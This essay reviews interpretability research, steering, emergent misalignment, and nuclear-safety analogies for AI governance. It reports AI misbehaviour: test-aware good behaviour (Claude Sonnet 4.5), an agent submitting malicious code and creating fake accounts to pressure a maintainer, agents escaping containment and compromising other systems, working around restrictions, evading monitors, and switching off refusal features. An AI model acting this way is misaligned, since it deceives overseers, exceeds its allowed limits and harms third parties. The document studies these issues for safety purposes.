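Large models store facts that developers may want to correct, so it would help to know where each fact is stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finding where a model stores a fact shows where to edit the model to change it.

Researchers have located facts in language models with a method called causal tracing. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model might assign "Seattle" a probability of 92%. The researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.1%. They then copy the activations of a few neighbouring layers from the original run into the noisy one. If the probability recovers, those layers probably carry the fact.

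Hase and colleagues changed facts in GPT-J with ROME, a method that alters the weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. ROME originally edited layer 6 of GPT-J because tracing, averaged over many facts, had pointed to the early layers. The team took 652 facts that GPT-J got right and edited each at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the greatest possible rise.

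Locating a fact in the model did not appear to help with editing it, because edits generally worked no better in layers where tracing had found the fact. The correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

These percentages make the finding look a little stronger than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. In those tests, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

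"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that a model builds up information gradually from layer to layer, so an edit in one place can override what several others contribute. Tracing shows where a fact passes through the model, which may not be where an edit will work. The experiment shows that people had mistaken one kind of knowledge for the other, not that understanding is useless for control. Tracing did help in choosing a token position for the edit, since it pointed to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

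### Steering compared with prompting

Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. In the simplest version, researchers find a direction v that stands for a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and add a multiple of it to the activations h at one layer:

new h = h + αv

A larger α should make the model mention the bridge more. One way to find v, called difference-in-means, is to average the activations for texts about the bridge and subtract the average for other texts. Another is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each list of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. Researchers don't choose the features in advance, and another language model usually labels them afterwards.

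Prompting, or telling the model in words to mention the bridge, requires no knowledge of its internals. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 500 concepts, using two small Google models with about 2 and 9 billion weights. Another model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3/(1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5. A single zero makes the overall score zero, as when an answer mentions the bridge but ignores the question.

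They also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detecting a concept | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
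| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe is a simple classifier that finds a direction separating texts with a concept from texts without it. It was among the best methods for detecting concepts and among the worst for steering the model. Choosing autoencoder features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. A direction that detects a concept may not be the one that makes the model use it.

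Prompting's scores also rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, whereas ReFT-r1 scored no better on the larger model.

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the autoencoders' poor results were partly due to poor labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up in *Steering LLMs?* by running posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums through the larger model and looking for features that were active on posts with a certain tag, such as "baseball", and inactive on the rest. With the 50 best matches from each forum, autoencoders steered about as well as LoRA on several forums. In this case, knowing more about what the features meant improved control. But prompting also improved, probably because the new labels were simpler, and it still worked better than either method. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "*controlled* damage" and expect it to be more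 useful for research than in products.

Prompting changes a model's activations, so a steering method can try to reproduce those changes directly. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) found that common steering methods did not change activations the way prompting does. The paper's own method varies the strength of its change to the activations from token to token, as a prompt does, and compares well with prompting on AxBench. Prompting still worked better when the instructions were more complex.

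The broadest comparison so far, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), is also less favourable to steering. It tested 23 methods on the same two models and measured damage to fluency, knowledge, mathematics, resistance to misuse and other qualities. On the larger model, a version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the rating for containing the concept by 1.30 points out of 2, but worsened eleven other measures by an average of 12% of their range. No steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also causing more side effects. When the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the smaller model usually still expressed the concept, but with 11 of 13 methods its answers followed the instruction less closely than in English.

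These benchmarks favour prompting in one respect, because developers train models to follow prompts, and mentioning a topic is an easy instruction to follow. They also use small models from 2024. A fairer test of what steering adds would use a behaviour that is hard to change by prompting.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports an early study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered 129 two-choice questions without a mistake. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing. They traced the errors to features for harm and refusal, which together kept parts of the model from attending to the right answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Explaining this one behaviour clearly helped the researchers control it, though anyone who can switch off a refusal in this way can also misuse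 the method.

The other case involved Claude Sonnet 4.5, shortly before its release. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recounts how Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour in the model, which had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of roughly 8%. Telling the model in a prompt that it was not being tested would probably have worked less well, since that may make a test seem more likely. The researchers needed only one direction and evidence that it affected behaviour, not a full explanation of the model. The subtraction only partly removed the model's recognition of tests, so the true rate may have been higher.

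It is still hard to tell in advance which directions will affect a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour.

### Emergent misalignment

Training, developers' usual method of control, can have effects that nobody expects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and does not tell the user. The examples contained nothing about people, politics or AI. Afterwards, the model answered some unrelated questions by praising violence or saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

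In an early comparison experiment, the assistant's code in the training examples was the same, but the user asked for insecure code for a class on security. The broad misalignment did not appear. It apparently depended on what the examples implied about the assistant, rather than on the code itself.

The finding is a good test of understanding because specialists had not foreseen it. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. The people who train such models knew the training formula exactly and had the weights, but they could not predict how a few thousand examples would change the whole model.

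A partial explanation followed within months. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such training. A few features had become more active, and the most important one is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this feature's direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned model's activations reduced them. On this account, the training strengthens a kind of character that the model had already learned from its earlier training text, so the model also takes on that character's other habits. The explanation covers the model's overall behaviour but not how the examples strengthen that character.

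Understanding the model's internals contributed less to the remedies. The same researchers restored normal behaviour through ordinary fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples. Another remedy builds on the security-class comparison. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became misaligned more broadly. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the broader misalignment fell by 75–90%. Behavioural experiments alone could have suggested this remedy. The internal features are more useful for detecting the problem, because a developer can check them without guessing which questions will reveal it.

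Later methods also look for traces of training that testers might miss. Diff Mining, which the research programme MATS lists among its 2026 work, extracts tokens that hint at what a model was fine-tuned on. It found more than a third of the biases deliberately planted in models, without prior information about them. That is useful for an auditor, but the method missed most of the biases.

Narrow training can also have broad benefits. The research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that models carry good behaviour over to new situations better when their training explains why to behave well, in varied contexts, than when it only shows what to do. But it also mentions that training on texts that describe monitoring or test design led models to evade monitors and to score as safer on benchmarks.

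### Should researchers start from the parts?

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary whose author has worked on a rival approach, argues that researchers should put fewer resources into explaining models neuron by neuron and should plan on the assumption that this will not succeed. Like Anderson in *More Is Different*, the author points out that a system can be described at different levels. Meteorologists do not follow individual molecules, and psychologists do not explain a decision by listing each neuron's contribution.

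Another argument is that advanced models are too large for a person to understand completely. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. If that explanation captured everything the model does, developers could replace the model with something far smaller. An explanation that leaves things out will tend to omit rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

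The commentary supports this with the field's record:

- Saliency maps, which are supposed to show what part of an image a model relied on, hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random numbers.
- In BERT, an early language model, a neuron that seemed to have a clear meaning in one set of texts responded to quite different sentences in another.
- Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the neurons behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and these neurons explained less when the format of the task changed slightly.
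- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

The argument from size is a persuasive reason to doubt that a person could remember a complete explanation of a large model, but a much weaker reason to doubt that partial explanations are useful. A paragraph on how a refusal feature disturbs Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers can be useful without covering the rest of the model. A long explanation could also be useful if software can search it. The modular-addition network is an exception to the argument because a short formula can replace its scores and even lower the measure of error, but few of the tasks people give to large models follow such a simple rule.

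The author recommends starting with a high-level description of the model, using representation engineering. This approach looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthens or suppresses them. According to the commentary, this has made models more honest and more robust to attack. But linear artificial tomography, a method from the original work on representation engineering, scored only 0.127 for steering in AxBench, slightly below the autoencoders that the commentary dismisses. Wu and colleagues tested one simple version of representation engineering, on topics rather than honesty, so their result does not refute the approach, but it suggests that describing a model at a higher level does not guarantee control over it.

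Supporters of mechanistic work can point to Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which behavioural tests gave a falsely reassuring result. If a model can recognise a test, more tests of the same kind will not help much, and evidence from inside the model becomes more valuable. Gathering that evidence does not require an account of every circuit.

The two best-known company teams have since moved away from seeking complete explanations. In December 2025 Nanda, who had led the modular-addition study, announced with Engels and colleagues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring the results.

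### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later Anthropic's team described a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

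One reason is that developers are losing another source of information, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. People or other models can read it for signs of trouble, but newer models do more of the work without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The update also cites a need to investigate real incidents and predict how training will affect a model's behaviour.

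The most promising tools translate a model's activations into ordinary language. Anthropic has trained Claude to do this with its own activations, using a technique it calls natural language autoencoders. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the technique revealed that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested but did not say so. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on models in use, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

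This kind of monitor provides state knowledge rather than system understanding. It may show that a model represents its situation as a possible test without explaining what caused this or how it will affect the model's behaviour. The monitor's translation of activations into text can also be fluent but wrong. Researchers can check a translation by changing the activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the text suggests, but they cannot do this for every sentence a monitor produces.

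### Models that act with tools

The modular-addition study explained all of a very small model. The studies of stored facts and of Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals examined parts of larger models. The steering benchmarks and the work on emergent misalignment tested whole models, mostly on one question at a time.

Many models now work as agents that run programs, browse websites and send messages over many steps. Unlike in a benchmark such as AxBench, each action changes what the model sees next, people react to it, and errors have more chances to occur. A steering method that fails once in a thousand responses would look almost perfect in AxBench, but an agent steered this way would have an 18% chance of failing at least once in 200 steps, if the failures are independent.

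In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Another case shows that a model's answers may predict its actions poorly. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in replays of the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, the same model often said that attacking would be harmful.

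Lindsey's team has put much of its recent effort into explaining such incidents after they happen. To prevent them, Anthropic has also used a simpler measure, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations after its October report. It could do this without knowing why the model had acted as it did.

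## Arguments from reactors to AI

Suspending internet access is a blunt safety measure, and people who want a better one often look to the nuclear industry. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Most deal with the early history of fission, strategy between rival powers, or treaties and international agencies, so they concern bombs more than power stations. Newer works draw on reactor regulation for ideas such as independent inspection, liability rules, reporting of near misses, and requiring developers to show that risks stay below thresholds set in advance.

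Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. For example, we can learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI because software is harder to monitor than uranium. This is a reasonable way to collect policy ideas, but anyone who uses the difficulty of controlling reactors as evidence that AI will be hard to control must show that AI shares the causes of that difficulty.

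### If well-understood reactors fail, will AI fail more?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nuclear reactors still have accidents even though their theory is well understood and engineers test their components to extremes. AI has no comprehensive theory and much looser industry standards, so they conclude that keeping it safe is even harder.

This argument works only if understanding helps to prevent accidents, because otherwise AI developers' lack of understanding would not make AI more dangerous. The accident record shows that understanding does help, but also that people understood the reactors less well than the argument assumes. Hendrycks and colleagues describe Chernobyl as a safety test mishandled by an inadequately prepared night shift, which resembles the Soviet account of 1986. The revised account supports their argument better, because it attributes much of the disaster to calculations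 that nobody had done and warnings that never reached the crew.

Poor understanding makes an AI system more dangerous than it would otherwise be, but whether the system is more dangerous than a reactor also depends on what it can do, how fast its errors grow and how much safety margin it has. Few people can explain how their spam filter works, for example, but its mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

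Two examples from Hendrycks and colleagues show what poor understanding can lead to. During a code clean-up, researchers at OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of a reward, and a model they were training to write uplifting text produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight. The program KataGo plays the board game Go far better than people do, but researchers found a flaw that let amateurs beat it consistently. Hendrycks and colleagues advise organisations to make sure that accidents do not grow into catastrophes, rather than rely on eliminating accidents. Three Mile Island supports this advice, since half the core melted but the containment building held.

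### Speed, narrow margins and Chicago Pile-1

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares name four difficulties that make reactors hard to control: speed, a narrow margin for error, a process that amplifies itself, and complications that make the machine behave unexpectedly. They expect AI that is smarter than people to have all four, and they think its builders lack the understanding that kept the Chicago pile safe.

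Their online supplement, If Anyone Builds It, points out that Fermi's pile had no containment building, inspectors or thick rulebooks, and that high-school dropouts stacked the graphite. It argues that disaster "was avoided by understanding, not by safety theater". Fermi knew before he started that the reaction would grow exponentially once k passed 1, and he knew how far past 1 he could safely go.

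That is a fair description of what Fermi knew, but it understates the importance of measurement and safety margins. The team's early estimates of k were wrong by at least five times the amount by which the finished pile's k exceeded 1, so they relied on nightly measurements to decide when to stop. The cadmium strips and safety rods were also real safeguards. The supplement also exaggerates the danger when it describes a reactor as exploding if k rises another 0.65%. Physicists have deliberately exceeded that threshold since 1945, using machines designed to end the resulting burst by themselves.

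Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Fermi could have been wrong. They mention Castle Bravo, a 1954 bomb test that released three times the expected energy because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel was inert. They also imagine an unknown effect that grew with the neutron level and raised k faster than anyone could respond. A previously unknown effect of roughly this kind appeared at Hanford in 1944, but it came from xenon, which lowered k.

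Of the four difficulties, speed most clearly applies to AI, since an agent can take many actions before a person has read about the first. Self-amplification is plausible because AI can help with AI research. Whether that process would run away depends on how much further progress each advance makes possible, a quantity similar to k in a reactor.

Fermi could track how close his pile was to critical by measuring its neutrons. In a pile below critical, each stray neutron leads to 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, where k is the average number of neutrons that each one produces in the next generation. That total is 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. AI researchers have no agreed quantity to track in this way. Nobody knows how narrow the margin is for AI, or whether there is a sharp threshold.

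The supplement addresses this uncertainty in an invented dialogue about a pile that nobody understands. Simplicio sees no reason to stop adding bricks while scientists disagree about where the danger begins, and he expects the process to reach a harmless limit. Salviati replies that the disagreement is a reason to stop, and that the limit may be too high to help. The BORAX tests partly support both, since steam ended the smaller surges harmlessly but acted too late in the last one.

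Salviati is right that not knowing where a threshold lies does not make it safe to continue. How much caution this justifies depends on how strong the evidence is that a threshold exists. Physicists had measured neutron multiplication in uranium directly, whereas the evidence for AI so far consists mainly of arguments about what more capable systems would do.

### Does "not enough" mean "not needed"?

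Reactor accidents can also seem to support the opposite conclusion about understanding. If people understood reactors and still lost control of them, perhaps explaining AI models will not help much either, and developers should spend the money on something else. The AI Frontiers commentary also calls for spending less on explaining models neuron by neuron, but mainly because its author expects that work to fail.

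Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, come closer to this argument. They criticise the AI industry for treating good test results as proof of safety, and they list interpretability among the technical approaches that often leave front-line developers or users responsible for safety. They still call good model-level properties "necessary for responsible design", but say these do not establish safety on their own.

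Something can be necessary even if it is not enough on its own. Working pumps did not prevent core damage at Three Mile Island, but reactors still need pumps.

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, lists four conditions for control, based on Leveson's work. A controller needs a goal that includes safety limits, a way to affect the system, a way to find out the system's state, and a model of how the system behaves. Suppose that for some AI system the first three conditions each have a 90% chance of being met, the model condition has a 20% chance, and the chances are independent. Then the chance of meeting all four is

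0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 15%

Doubling the chance of an adequate model doubles the result to 29%, while making one of the other conditions certain raises it only to 16%. The numbers are invented, but they show how improving understanding can help most even when understanding alone is not enough.

The model does not always have to be detailed, as the household thermostat shows. Better understanding achieves little if nobody acts on it, as the engineer at Babcock & Wilcox found.

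Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, draw a more sensible lesson from Three Mile Island. The operators improvised because they could not form an accurate picture of the reactor. Barkett and colleagues therefore want developers to treat interpretability as a prerequisite for safety and to fund it accordingly.

### Building AI to be safe from the start

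In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) draw a design lesson from Chernobyl. In their account, early reactors had inherent weaknesses, which engineers controlled with added safety devices. Disasters showed that such devices can fail in exceptional circumstances, so engineers looked for reactors that were safe by design. AI developers still work as the early engineers did, training a model on a mass of text and then adding good behaviour, which users or further training can undo.

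Aydin and colleagues propose "model raising" as an alternative. Developers would rewrite the training text as the experiences of a single "I", who might be reading *Moby-Dick* or learning about forestry from a grandfather who also teaches care for the land. The material would progress from simple to difficult and express the chosen values from the start. The researchers expect this to make a model's skills hard to separate from its values.

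Their history is only partly right. The danger at Chernobyl came from the design of the rods and the core together, which supports the call for better design but does not show that added devices are unreliable. Engineers were already interested in passive safety before the disaster, since the EBR-II tests took place 23 days earlier. Much of the later improvement came from changing existing plants, including the other RBMKs.

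Engineers could make EBR-II shut itself down because they could calculate how much reactivity it would lose for each degree of warming. A more serious problem for the analogy is that nobody can yet calculate how a change in training text will affect a model's values, which is why emergent misalignment surprised specialists. Model raising might produce more robust values, but only experiments could show this. Researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on the rewritten version, fine-tune both on the insecure code that caused emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, and compare them. Aydin and colleagues propose model raising but report no such results.

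They would also have existing models rewrite the text, so the new model could inherit the old ones' mistakes. If its values were hard to remove, those mistakes would be hard to correct. Reactor designers face a similar trade-off with the Doppler effect, which helps in some accidents and hinders in others.

Aydin and colleagues concede that their method may not be enough on its own and could serve as an additional layer of security. Using it that way would be closer to nuclear practice, which combines sound design with several safeguards. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) recommend such "defence in depth" for AI in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, but they consider cybersecurity an especially rich source of methods.

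Counting safety layers is not enough, because one accident can disable several of them. When a bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961, one of the bombs it released had four safety mechanisms. The break-up disabled two and the fall disengaged a third, so a single switch prevented a nuclear explosion. Similarly, a monitor trained in much the same way as the model it watches could miss the errors that the model makes.

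The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants a more radical change. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) compares making existing AI safe to making whatever arrives in an alien spaceship safe for humanity. He would build systems from parts that people understand and prove mathematically that the systems are safe. One example is a program that only selects the next valid step in a proof.

Russell says that developers who did this properly would not need to test, but nuclear engineering does not support that claim. EBR-II's engineers had good equations and still worked up to their full-power test in stages. A proof also covers only written requirements, and the Mars Polar Lander was probably lost because a necessary requirement was never written down.

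### Can AI meet a numerical risk limit?

Russell also wants governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Regulators already do something like this for reactors. The American goal, for example, is less than one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. Published guesses about the risk from AI are far higher. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%. A 10% chance spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, which is 35 times the American goal for core damage, even though core damage would do much less harm than an AI catastrophe.

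The estimates of "doom" that Axios lists are personal judgements, and they go as high as 99.99%. Some people mean human extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. A core damage frequency is instead calculated by adding up the estimated frequencies of the accident sequences that analysts have listed, so it leaves out any sequence they missed.

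Reactor analysts can at least compare their totals with decades of operating experience. For a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, there is no complete list of failure modes and no comparable record. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), found that the best technical approaches often lack the quantitative risk estimates available in other safety-critical fields.

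Developers can sometimes obtain a number without such a list by counting failures. If a model completes n independent tests without failing, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure in 95% of such test runs. Suppose that people then give the model 100 million tasks a day:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed without a failure | Failures a day at that rate |
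|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 tasks | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 1 |

Nobody could test a reactor this often. But the method works only if testers can recognise a failure, the tests resemble real use, and the model behaves the same way in both. The last two conditions may not hold, because attackers search for unusual inputs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test. The count also does not measure how likely a failure is to become a catastrophe. To estimate that, analysts need to know what the model is connected to and what could go wrong there, so they still need a list of accident sequences.

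A regulator could therefore set a testable limit for a particular event under stated conditions, but nobody can now calculate the total risk of an AI catastrophe. Russell's more detailed proposal partly allows for this. In the Handelsblatt interview *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he says that companies must prove their systems safe, but that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft. In the 2024 talk he instead suggests "red lines", which would require developers to prove that a system will not copy itself without permission, break into other computers or advise terrorists on biological weapons.

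Russell says companies cannot make such statements with high confidence because of the technology they have chosen. If he is right, a strict requirement for proof would in effect ban those systems until methods improve. A government might have good reasons for such a ban, but it should not present the limit as requiring only a routine calculation that developers have neglected.

Others doubt that probabilities should be central. Dobbe, following Leveson, prefers to identify conditions that a system must never enter and build safeguards against them. Kroll and colleagues warn that multiplying small failure rates, especially ones supplied by a component's manufacturer, creates a false sense of control. General Electric's 1966 estimate is a good example, though such figures can still help engineers set priorities.

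### Is safety a property of the organisation?

Dobbe argues that safety is a property of the whole system of software, people and institutions, so nobody can build it into a model alone. In the Netherlands, authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefits fraud, partly with the help of a risk classification system. Many families fell into debt and some lost their homes. Dobbe points out that the authorities did not adequately understand how a false accusation would affect a family. A more accurate classifier would have led to fewer false accusations, but the families also needed a fair way to contest them.

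Kroll and colleagues describe a different failure, in a program that selected American patients for extra care. It used past healthcare costs as a measure of how ill people were. Black patients spent far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not realize that their choice of measure introduced it.

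Kroll and colleagues conclude from accidents such as Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Fukushima that people knew the hazards well beforehand and failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. The unsent instructions at Babcock & Wilcox and the letter about the RBMK's control rods fit this conclusion. Xenon at Hanford does not, and neither does LaSalle, where the licensing calculation was wrong. Researchers who start from disasters will also tend to find warnings that proved correct. They would need to know how many similar warnings were not followed by accidents to judge how much weight a warning should have had.

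Barkett and colleagues explain how competent people can stop noticing a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts. Engineers had seen seals in the booster rockets erode on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the erosion seemed more acceptable. The hot drain pipe and the alarms that were always lit at Three Mile Island were further examples.

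They identify four causes of such drift: pressure to deliver, false confidence from past success, divisions within an organisation that keep information from decision-makers, and oversight that loses its independence. They see all four in AI companies, but admit that their evidence is also consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions. To tell the difference, they suggest tracking whether changes to companies' safety policies follow new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or moves by competitors, which would suggest drift. They leave that study to future research.

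In the October 2026 opinion piece *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj recommends the nuclear industry as a model of self-regulation. Bhardwaj argues that AI companies are hostages of one another because if one pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow. American nuclear companies set up INPO to share experience after Three Mile Island, but a government regulator with the power to close plants backed up this self-regulation. Most electricity companies also had local monopolies then, so they lost no customers by helping one another, whereas AI companies compete directly. Barkett and colleagues also warn against relying on self-regulation, citing the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes after Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work.

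The organisational argument is convincing as long as it does not replace the technical one. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI", which they think distract from the surrounding system. Yet in July 2026, according to an OpenAI report that Barkett and colleagues cite, agents under evaluation escaped containment by combining several exploits and compromised another company's systems. Explaining this requires studying the agents' behaviour as well as the company's precautions. A better safety culture at the RBMK's design institute would have helped mainly by getting the control rods changed. Good organisations are more likely to correct the faults they know about, but even a long investigation at Phénix did not establish the cause with certainty.

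### How AI differs from a reactor

A reactor does not model its operators or pursue goals, so xenon builds up in the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. An AI model can behave differently when it recognises a test, and an agent pursuing a task may look for a way around a restriction. Russell thinks that training on human text makes this worse, because a model that imitates people may acquire human goals and pursue them for itself. These possibilities make AI harder to control and test results harder to trust. But operators can tell a model what they want in ordinary language, and this often works well.

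Reactor physics, such as the delayed-neutron fraction of uranium-235, is also fixed, whereas each training run produces a new model to which an earlier explanation may not apply. But engineers cannot change that physics, while developers can retrain a model whose behaviour they dislike. In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares grant that this freedom could make AI easier to manage than a nuclear plant if developers knew exactly what they were doing, but they think nobody is close to that.

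Reactors come in a few main designs and do one job, so when one plant has a fault, the owners of similar plants know what to check. People use a general-purpose AI model for thousands of jobs and keep finding new ones, which makes it much harder to list the possible accidents. But because millions of people may use the same model, its developers can learn about a common fault within days and correct it for everyone who uses their service.

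Perhaps AI's greatest advantage over reactors is that researchers can save a model, put it in a dangerous simulated situation, then restore it and try again with one detail changed. The UK AI Security Institute did this with the scenario in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a software project. Engineers at Phénix could not rerun the events they were investigating. Running many tests can also reveal failures too rare to notice in a few hundred trials.

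Copying also has disadvantages. Identical copies share the same flaws, so a thousand copies checking one another provide much less protection than a thousand independent checks. If someone steals or publishes a model's weights, the developer cannot recall them. Hatz's survey notes that this has no direct nuclear parallel.

Shutdown is simpler for AI in one respect, because a model has nothing like the decay heat that melted the cores at Fukushima. A model stops acting once its developer stops running it, if no other copy is active. The effects of its earlier actions remain, including any malicious code it has placed in other people's software.

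Finally, the nuclear industry survived its accidents and could learn from them. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned of an AI "Chernobyl" in Kennedy (2026), *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*. Russell told NDTV that the head of one AI company had privately called a disaster on that scale the best case, because it would make governments regulate AI. Yudkowsky and Soares object that humanity would get only one attempt at superintelligent AI. If the first serious failure could kill everyone, this difference outweighs most of the advantages of AI, but the likelihood of such a failure is disputed.

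AI developers can already learn from smaller incidents, although these may not show how a much more capable system would fail. Developers could also miss the lessons, as the nuclear industry did after a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1977.
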